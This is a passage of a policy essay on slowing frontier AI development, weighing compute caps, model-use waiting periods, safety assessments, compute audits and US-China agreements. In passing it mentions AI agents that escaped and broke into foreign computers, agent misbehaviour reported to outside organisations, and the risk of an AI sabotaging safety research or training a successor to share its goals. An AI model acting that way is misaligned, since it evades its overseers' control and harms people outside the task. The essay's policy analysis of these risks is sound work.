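One reader of StanislavKrym's post about the delay asked whether it was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a group of models and be using its compute for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose this. The evaluators from METR and two other organisations who now work inside Anthropic could answer the question if they were free to publish how the company used its compute during those weeks.

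More broadly, some critics suspect that the leading companies call for limits to protect their own position. If everyone slows down equally, the leading companies keep their lead, and large companies can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than small ones. Sacks has accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour.

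That suspicion doesn't fit all of Amodei's proposals. A rule against using new models for research would most hurt the company with the best model, which has the most to gain from using it to build the next one. A cap that let followers catch up would also hurt the leader most. Audits and licences are much more likely to help established companies, so the suspicion is strongest where a proposal would add paperwork without limiting what the leaders do.

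Other critics think Anthropic is doing far too little. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety. Amodei says Anthropic's example pulls its competitors towards safer practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic also pulls its competitors into a faster race towards superintelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but argues that a leader has more influence over the others.

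A reader of StanislavKrym's post explained why a worried company might still refuse to stop alone. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if a careful company develops it quickly, and a 60% chance if a less careful one does. The careful company would then make a good outcome less likely by dropping out. This reasoning is sound if the company is right that it is more careful, but if every company believes this about itself, none will stop.

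### Why public opinion hasn't set the pace

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of adults said it was moving too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties said too fast. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

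These polls don't show what people would give up for a slower pace, or what they want the government to do. Someone who says AI is moving too fast might want a halt to frontier training, protection for their job or no data centre near their home. Many of the same people use AI every day, and what they pay for it helps fund the next model.

Opponents of AI also have fewer ways to obstruct it than opponents of nuclear power had. Local groups could fight each reactor's licence, but an AI company needs no licence to train a model. Local campaigns can delay data centres, which need land, power and local permits, but a company can often build somewhere else.

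Voters got their first real chance to pressure Washington in the November 2026 midterm elections, in which a backlash against AI and data centres played a large part. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority for a new Democratic majority. That majority doesn't take office until January 2027. Trump can veto any bill it passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress.

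## How much time would limits on AI development buy?

A law to slow AI down would have to limit something specific, such as the chips a company uses for research, the models its researchers use, or the date on which it starts a training run. The choice matters because postponing one step by six weeks may postpone dangerous AI by only a few days.

Most of the published estimates come from the AI Futures Project, whose members want a pause as soon as possible. The project usually measures the delay to two milestones. The first is when AI does AI research as well as the best human researchers, so companies can fully automate that research. The second is when AI can do nearly all white-collar work.

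### What drives AI progress

Companies improve AI by training models with more compute and by finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. Finding those algorithms involves coming up with ideas, writing code to test them, and running the tests, which also takes compute. AI agents now do a growing share of this work.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, in which the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour includes people and AI, and compute means the chips they use for research. Ten times as much labour makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast, because researchers have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Cutting compute by 90% slows progress by only about 65%.

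People disagree about how much AI's own labour already contributes to AI development. METR studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks. Its main finding, as reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Its estimate of the current pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

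Tadepalli puts AI's share of the speed-up below 50%. When AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments, and that extra compute explains part of the speed-up. A government would gain more time by limiting research compute if Tadepalli is right, but by keeping new models out of research if METR is right.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. It measures AI by its "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a person. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cite evidence that time horizons double about every seven months, so halving compute growth would lengthen the doubling time to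 about 14 months. But the model assumes that AI can't set off a runaway improvement in its own software without more chips, and such a runaway is one of the main worries of people who want to slow AI.

A government can limit chips within its own borders much more easily than it can limit ideas. It can also regulate which models may be used for research, when companies may start training, and which models they may use or sell.

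### A cap on compute for research

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of its compute that a company can spend on capabilities research. They define this as any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. The company would use the rest of its chips for other purposes, as in their example:

| Use of compute | Without a cap | With a cap |
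|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The remaining 1–2% serves customers but also feeds into training.

Under Tadepalli's formula, cutting research's share of compute from 64% to 19% would slow algorithmic progress to about 58% of its previous pace, if the amount of labour stayed the same. A 15% cap would slow it to about 52%, so a year's progress would take nearly two years. The slowdown could be larger in practice, because AI systems that do research run on the same limited compute.

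Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a burst of very rapid progress as AI improves itself, by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. They published the proposal quickly and say they aren't very confident in any one detail.

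A cap on the share of compute used for research also doesn't limit the amount. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) assumes that compute grows by about 180% a year. At that rate, a company that cut its research share from 64% to 15% would regain its original amount of research compute in about 17 months, though it would still have less than a quarter of what it would have had without the cap. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests a fixed limit as one option, such as 10% of what a company spends on compute at the end of 2026.

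The main loophole is that a company could describe capabilities research as something else. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more useful. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a way to avoid judging each project. Companies would have to use perhaps 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for research they publish in full, including the code, with few exceptions. A company would have little reason to hide valuable capabilities research in the 25%, because its competitors could copy it.

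Compute caps have some political advantages. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls them "input limits" and thinks they are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move some of its compute from research to running models. David Sacks, who doubts the case for recursive self-improvement, has made a similar argument for using compute on good products. A politician who wants cheaper and more widely available AI can therefore support a cap without accepting that AI might cause a catastrophe. But Leicht thinks companies could game such caps fairly easily.

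Dean and Larsen would give most of the freed compute to customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines moving compute from customers to safety research. In Gan's model, if full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, doing this early lowers the chance to 51% without delaying any new capability. A 25% chance falls to 14%. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. However, the model allows only a limited delay to each capability, so it doesn't show that a much longer slowdown would be pointless. The results also depend on how productive safety research turns out to be, which nobody knows.

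### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

Under Amodei's proposal, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Researchers would keep working with older models, so the rule would slow their work without stopping it.

Suppose that building a new model takes eight months at today's speed, and that each new model doubles the speed of research. Without a waiting period, the next four models take 8, 4, 2 and 1 months, or 15 months in total. If researchers must wait two months before using each new model, they start the next project at the old speed, and the four models take 8, 5, 3 and 2 months, or 18 in total. Each wait adds only one month because work continues during it, but as research speeds up, that month becomes a larger share of each project, and the fourth model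 takes twice as long as it would have without the wait.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait stayed in force throughout, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. Lifland calls that "non-negligible" and also values the practice it would give the company.

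The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so its main loophole is that a company could upgrade a model in many small steps, none large enough to trigger the rule. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes two other loopholes. A company could have a publicly released model do the research and then bring the results back into the company, or it could use a competitor's released model.

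A longer wait would have more effect. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested nine months, and Westover has suggested six. They think making researchers use older models also delays the point at which an AI could sabotage safety research or train its successor to share its own goals. A compute cap wouldn't stop a company from immediately giving that work to its newest model.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a forum post, rates compute caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, so the post recommends both if that is politically possible. If only one is likely to pass, it recommends pushing for that one.

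### Delaying a training run

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining has a much smaller effect, delaying dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because the company's other research continues. The AI Futures Project thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay.

Suppose a company starts a 12-week training run six weeks late, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a given model tenfold each year. Over those six weeks, the compute needed falls by about 23%. The run then takes about nine weeks, so the model is only about three weeks late. If the new model makes research 10% faster, researchers who get it three weeks late lose about two days' progress (10% of 21 days), and later models arrive about two days late.

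The numbers would be very different if a company halted its experiments and algorithm research as well as its training. A six-week pause would then delay its progress by about six weeks.

Lifland's estimate seems to contradict Amodei, who expects other work to make up for only some of the delay, but they may be talking about delays to different models. The next model could be several weeks late while the first dangerous model, perhaps a generation or two afterwards, is hardly late.

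Continued research is therefore the main loophole in any rule that covers only training runs. It also creates a stockpile of unused algorithms, which Lifland warns somebody could steal before training resumes. Even if dangerous AI arrives on almost the same date, the six weeks may still be worthwhile if Anthropic's alignment and security work reduces the risk.

### Blocking models that fail a safety assessment

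Governments could instead let companies develop AI as fast as they like until a model fails a safety assessment. To pass, a developer would have to convince outside assessors that the model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. A developer that failed would have to stop until it passed. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a company from releasing a model publicly, and from training or using it internally, with a clear process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

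The delay from this approach depends on how many models fail. It ranges from the time the assessments take, if every model passes, to a pause with no fixed end, if no model can pass. Supporters see this variation as an advantage, because the approach slows dangerous models without holding back safe ones.

A limit on risk also gives companies a reason to make their models safer. Lifland and colleagues imagined companies agreeing to use algorithms that were only a tenth as efficient but much safer, because this would lower their assessed risk. A simple compute cap would not reward companies for doing so. In August, Lifland and colleagues thought a risk limit enforced by independent assessors was probably the ideal policy, though harder to run well and more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

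In an essay that the same group published in November, Westover argues that this is the wrong way to slow AI now. Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a highly capable model is safe, so assessors would have to rely on contested judgements while under heavy pressure to approve models. They might also favour some companies over others. Westover worries that companies would keep taking the same risks, but with official approval.

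Westover thinks even perfect assessments could come too late. A thief could steal the recipe for a dangerous model before its developer had asked permission to use it, and a country that waited until the last moment would have little time to negotiate with its rivals. Slowing down today also shows that a company is serious more convincingly than a promise to stop in future.

According to elifland and romeo, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger would rather block companies from using risky models internally, mainly as part of a system of risk assessments, than move compute away from research. Lifland agrees with Amodei that governments should have the power to block a model, but doubts that any process could avoid contested decisions.

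Westover makes a strong case against relying on assessments alone. A busy assessor could fail to act on a warning, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face attack. But limits on inputs still take judgement. Someone has to decide whether to set the cap at 5%, 15% or 50%, and when to raise it, which requires some idea of how dangerous the models are.

Safety assessments also need a different kind of political support from pacing. Leicht separates pacing from safety regulation and points out that a person could want either without the other. Somebody who dislikes detailed safety rules might still accept a slower pace because it gives society time to adapt. Leicht suggests that pacing could also suit people who want rapid progress, since a frightened government might otherwise take control of the industry. It is harder to persuade such people to support safety assessments, because assessments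 require agreement on what a safe model is.

Leicht's third type of pacing, after input limits and safety gates, is a limit on how much progress companies can make at a time. This would directly target what most supporters of pacing care about. But a regulator would need a reliable measure of progress, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI measure progress differently. Leicht thinks a lasting policy would have to combine all three types in sequence, and that practical problems make most of the mechanisms "almost unworkable today".

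### Checking how companies use their compute

Enforcing almost any of these limits requires knowing what a company's chips are doing. Otherwise, a company could obey a waiting period in the data centres that auditors visit and run the forbidden model somewhere else. Lifland therefore argues that nearly every proposal short of switching the chips off needs verified compute disclosure, meaning regular reports on how a company uses its compute, checked by an outside auditor.

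In Dean and Larsen's version, a company first logs every job that runs on its chips, including who started it and how long it ran. Human and AI reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and convert the use of different types of chip into a common unit. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It also describes a random sample of about 30 projects that it says are not capabilities research, so that outsiders can judge whether it classified them honestly.

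Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat. They claim that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6% even then, but this figure is calculated for a proposed system rather than measured in a real audit. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reports using its full 15% cap for capabilities research could be using 21%, two-fifths more than the limit. Accurate audits matter more under stricter caps, because the same error under a 5% cap would let the company use 11%, more than twice the limit.

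The attacks that worry Dean and Larsen most include mislabelled research and compute outside the company's own records. They also recognise that executives could lie or employees could hide work from their bosses. They want companies to publish the figures in documents where a false statement has consequences, starting with the safety frameworks that California requires and later including financial reports. A chief executive who could face legal trouble over a wrong figure would have a good reason to check it.

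Companies could start publishing these reports before any law limits their research. A company that claimed to be slowing down could then prove it to its competitors, and regulators would have a tested system if they needed one later.

### How reliable are the estimates?

The AI Futures Project simulates how compute, algorithms, and human and AI labour will develop, and gives the median of a wide range of outcomes. Small changes to the assumptions can change the dates a lot. ronbodkin adapted the group's model to allow for the possibility that AI will be slow to learn which research results are useful outside the laboratory, since this is hard to measure. With slow learning, the adapted model predicts AI able to do nearly all white-collar work in February 2029. If AI learns this as quickly as the AI Futures Project assumes, the date is June 2027, close to the group's own median of July 2027.

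That one assumption changes the date by 20 months, which is more than the estimated effect of a 15% cap. The delay from a policy may be less uncertain than the date, because some errors shift the forecasts with and without the policy equally. But other errors change the delay too. For example, if AI contributes less to research than the group believes, keeping new models out of research will delay the date by less.

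The group prefers a pause, so it has a reason to emphasise how little the milder measures would achieve. However, it doesn't dismiss them entirely in its estimates, and others can explore a version of its model. The main weakness is that so many of the numbers come from one group and one family of models. Nobody has yet tried a national compute cap or a 90-day waiting period, so the forecasts can't be compared with actual results.

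Fist and Khan are less sure that governments will need such limits. They note that Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up in AI progress as of August 2026. They would prepare now by requiring more transparency, improving verification and defining which kinds of automated research are too risky. If companies then had to cut back on such research, they could move people and chips to defensive work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and Khan think society could gain more from this than from companies concentrating on their own research.

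Leicht expects American politicians to try to slow AI soon, whether or not anyone has a good plan. If further accidents frighten them, they may shut down a laboratory or ban new models. A carefully designed cap could do less damage, but only if somebody has worked out the details beforehand.

Whether a year would be enough depends on how hard the remaining safety problems are. If Amodei is right that a year or two could make a big difference, a strict compute cap might provide the first of those years. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

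## Could rival states agree on a slowdown and enforce it?

A country can slow its own AI companies on its own, but only for as long as it can tolerate its rivals gaining on it. After that it needs an agreement with them, and each side has to be able to tell whether the other is keeping it. The two countries that matter most in frontier AI are the United States and China.

### Can the United States slow down alone?

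Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. By these estimates, the extra year or two Amodei hopes for would use up the whole American lead.

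Months are an unreliable measure of a lead, though. If Chinese companies learn partly by copying American models, an American slowdown will leave them less to copy and may slow them down too. But the theft of the best American model's weights could eliminate the lead overnight.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the more important advantage is in chips. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. One leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if the two labs' models were equally good. The American lab could therefore slow down a great deal and still keep pace.

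Suppose a dangerous capability is 18 months away for the American lab at full speed. If the lab slowed to its Chinese counterpart's speed, it would need about 34 months (18 × 1.9), and its lead would stay the same. If it was also willing to give up a six-month lead, it could take 40 months. Slowing unilaterally would therefore buy 16 to 22 months.

Parrack adds that pacing might slow development less than people expect. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and it has had to notify more than 100 organisations about its agents' misbehaviour. A slower company might avoid some of these setbacks and have time to protect its models from spies. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many of them in its economy and armed forces.

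Parrack considers three ways this could go wrong: China might pool its chips when American companies can't, export controls might fail, or the United States might misjudge its lead and fall behind. Pooling would make a large difference. If China put all its chips into one project, an American company with a fifth of America's chips would have only 1.8 times as much compute as that project and, by the same reasoning, would do research only about 1.35 times as fast.

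Export controls are harder to judge. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they could still buy because China was building its own chip industry, which he said was probably many years behind. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the Commerce Department had just tightened the rules, including for data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent compute. Bessent was defending his own government's policy. If he is right, the American advantage in chips could survive a slowdown of a year or two, but a slowdown lasting decades would give China time to catch up.

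If the United States slowed down alone, the Chinese projects would also keep running. If they are as dangerous as the American ones, the world would gain time only until China reached the same point. Lifland would still have the United States pause its AI research immediately, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Lifland would have American companies resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

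### MIRI's proposal for a halt

Scher and colleagues drafted a full treaty for rival states negotiating a slowdown. It would stop the development of more capable general AI until people could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew on principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties for the same purpose.

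The MIRI treaty would limit the number of calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit as a precaution because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

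To enforce this, governments would find the world's existing AI chips and bring them into monitored data centres. Outside those centres, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy half the time, the 16 chips would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one.

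At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. They would check whether a data centre was running existing models or training new ones, and whether any medium-sized training run used only approved methods. The treaty also bans research that would make general AI more capable, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had broken that ban. Governments would enforce it by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence.

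A council of the United States and China would run the agreement at first and could add other members. The two countries would need to bring in almost every other country, because Scher and colleagues expect that the next closest one could catch up in a couple of years. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If a country tried to build superintelligence, members would apply diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then disrupt the project by whatever other means they chose, which could include sabotage or military force.

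The restrictions could end once researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt it would be long enough. They admit that leaders do not yet want such a treaty, so they suggest starting with transparency and building up to the treaty in stages.

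### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a slower path to superintelligence rather than a halt. The group recommends this scenario but does not predict it. In "Plan A", the United States and China act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the group, told Axios that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026).

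The agreement would ban runaway intelligence explosions but let companies in several countries keep scaling up their models slowly. Because the permitted scale would keep rising, regulators could not rely on a single FLOP threshold and would have to keep deciding how much further companies could safely go. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, the countries would spend the decade solving alignment, spreading control of the technology widely and keeping their decisions reversible.

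Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes the plan as a bargain over compute. It assumes that the most dangerous work needs large data centres and scarce chips, which other countries can find and monitor. Companies would also disclose their research, so a rival government could see what they were trying as well as how many chips they had. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that openness would also let people learn which methods are frightening and stop using them.

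Transparency would also help other companies and countries catch up. The group intends this because it fears that a few executives or officials could gain a monopoly over superintelligence. Narrowing the gap would make cheating less rewarding too. A government that broke the agreement by turning a large data centre over to a secret project would start only slightly ahead, and its rivals should notice in time to respond. If an agreement froze a large lead, the leader would have more to gain from cheating.

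| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | No superintelligence until it is safe, perhaps for decades | Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 |
| New frontier models | Banned | Allowed, at a slow pace |
| Research on better AI | Mostly banned | Continues in the open |
| Main things to monitor | Chips, training runs and researchers | Large data centres and research |
| Position of the countries that are behind | Stay behind in AI | Catch up |

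The plans differ mainly because their supporters disagree about whether fairly capable AI can help make later AI safe. Plan A depends on a decade of alignment research using steadily better models. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve alignment, and that systems strong enough to solve it may already be too dangerous to trust. But a halt lasting decades would sacrifice many of the benefits of AI and give a secret project decades to succeed. Semafor reports that some people who want faster AI development reject the premise of both plans, that superintelligence is likely to destroy humanity.

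Lifland would accept either agreement. Both would stop a race to superintelligence within the next few years, and governments could move from one to the other as they learned more about alignment.

### What could inspectors check?

Counting chips is the easiest part of enforcement. A few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Large data centres also use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Chips already sold are harder to count, because inspectors would have to trace them through sales records, intelligence and surprise visits. Scher and colleagues think voluntary declarations would not be enough, since each government would assume that the other was hiding chips.

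Finding out what the chips are doing is even harder. An inspector who reads a data centre's records on site can learn a lot, but may also learn a company's most valuable secrets. The same problem makes weapons inspections hard to agree on. Engineers are working on chips that could report only what kind of work they were doing. Scher and colleagues consider these tools immature, and point out that an owner could refuse to install the software if nobody knew where the chip was.

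Until such tools exist, an agreement would depend on on-site inspectors, or on simple rules that can be checked without seeing what the chips are computing. For example, it is much easier to verify that a group of chips is switched off than that it is being used only for safety research. Auditing compute reports within one country would give governments useful practice, but an American law against lying to auditors would do little to reassure China.

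A slower agreed pace requires better checks. Plan A would spread a year's progress over about ten years, so a secret project could overtake the open ones by working at more than a tenth of full speed. Under Greenblatt's formula, a project with a tenth of a leading lab's labour and a tenth of its research compute would reach that speed. A project with as much labour as the leading lab would need only 0.6% of its research compute. Much of the labour now comes from AI that also needs chips, so the true figure is probably between 0.6% and 10%.

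A strict slowdown therefore needs better inspection than a mild one. The 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope for in their audits would be good enough for a cap that roughly halved the pace of research, but a project hidden within that margin could advance faster than research under Plan A.

### Why better algorithms weaken a compute limit

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in about two years, and training it would no longer break the upper limit.

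Governments could respond by lowering the limits, but the 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single chip after about two and a half years to give the same protection. Eventually ordinary computers would be able to train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor all those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

A single discovery can also suddenly reduce the compute required for AI. One estimate is that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of normal progress. A completely different approach to AI might need far less compute than today's methods.

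A limit on compute also slows the search for better algorithms. If the limit cut research compute by 90%, and this slowed the search by about 65%, the 16-chip limit would take about seven years to fall to one chip. That would be long enough for many alignment projects, but not for a halt lasting decades.

This is why MIRI's draft treaty restricts research as well as chips. The draft describes restricting research as normally a bad idea, but says it would probably affect relatively few people, since only thousands or tens of thousands have the necessary skills. That estimate is from 2025. AI agents now do a growing share of the research, so a forbidden project would need fewer experts and have fewer potential whistleblowers.

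The same change weakens the treaty's focus on training. Scher and colleagues wrote that if a model could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people used it, as well as the training of new models. Because people may already be using such models, a treaty signed now would probably need more intrusive checks than the one Scher and colleagues drafted. Governments will also have more chips to find the longer they wait.

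### Would China agree?

China is far behind in compute, so an agreement that froze both countries' positions would leave it permanently in second place. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept such an agreement. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten China with "throttling" and use that threat to bargain for a mutual slowdown.

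A credible threat of this kind could deter a country from racing alone. In the earlier two-country example, at the lower risk figures, a country gets 9 by racing alone and 6 when both hold back, so a penalty of more than 3 would make racing alone the worse choice. The threat could also deter a government that doesn't believe AI is dangerous, because the penalty would apply whatever the government believed.

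But the United States has to be willing to carry out the threat. If it cut off more of China's chip supply, for example, American chipmakers would lose sales, and China could retaliate by restricting the rare earth metals that American industry needs. The two governments have also been trying to calm their trade dispute. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they have extended a trade truce until 10 January 2027 and agreed on a framework for reducing tariffs on $30 billion of goods.

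Pressure also does not reassure China that American companies will slow down. If the United States kept racing while punishing China for doing the same, Chinese leaders would reasonably see the policy as an attempt to hold their country back. Salib's threat therefore makes most sense alongside an offer, such as Plan A's promise to let others catch up. The threat is hard to combine with Parrack's idea that the United States can safely slow down because it will keep its huge advantage in compute. That idea may reassure American politicians, but Chinese leaders have little reason to sign an agreement that depends on the American advantage.

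### What governments have done

China has dismissed American talk of a slowdown as fear-mongering. It has also repeatedly called for international cooperation on AI safety, as President Xi Jinping did at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. These positions are compatible because a government can want shared rules and fewer accidents without wanting slower progress.

On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments warn each other about serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators left chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI within their trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

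Trump and Xi then agreed at their Washington summit to set up a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China kept the word AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical descriptions from both governments, so they seem to have agreed on the substance. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China responded warmly.

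The agreement does not limit chips, training or research. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's concern that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack. If an AI system escaped and broke into foreign computers, as OpenAI's agents did, the break-in could easily look like an attack.

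The next round of talks was due in November. Bessent expected it to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary did not mention those topics. By 17 November, neither government had announced a date. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen two days later, but neither government appears to have reported a separate round of talks by early December.

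In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Chinese account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism. The next day, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. When *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) covered the pledge on 28 November, neither side had explained how it would work.

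A promise about military decisions wouldn't slow AI development. It is also very hard to verify, because an inspector can't tell by examining a weapon whether a person will give the order to use it. The incident channel is more useful because it could help the two governments learn how to exchange technical information. The analyst Kyle Chan suggests starting with details that aren't sensitive. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before their first agreement to limit long-range missiles.

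Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and changes in American politics could strain relations before they progress much further.

On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. In 2027 Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China. Burnham plans to use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026).

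The Manchester Compact is still a proposal, and its four subjects don't include a limit on the pace of AI development. Disclosure and independent checks would still be a sensible start, and MIRI's treaty would begin with similar transparency measures. Trump's opposition to global regulation is an obstacle. Burnham could avoid it by making the compact voluntary, but a voluntary compact would do little to assure one country that another was slowing down.

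### Is enforcement itself a danger?

An authority strong enough to stop every country from building dangerous AI might also be strong enough to do great harm. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom examined how much power such an authority might need. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the others have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but a technology cannot be uninvented.

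His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. At present, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, states have no reliable way to solve their most serious shared problems, and among billions of people a few want to cause destruction. Bostrom calls this the "semi-anarchic default condition", and describes four ways in which a technology could make it disastrous:

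- Type-1: individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction, as if anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen.
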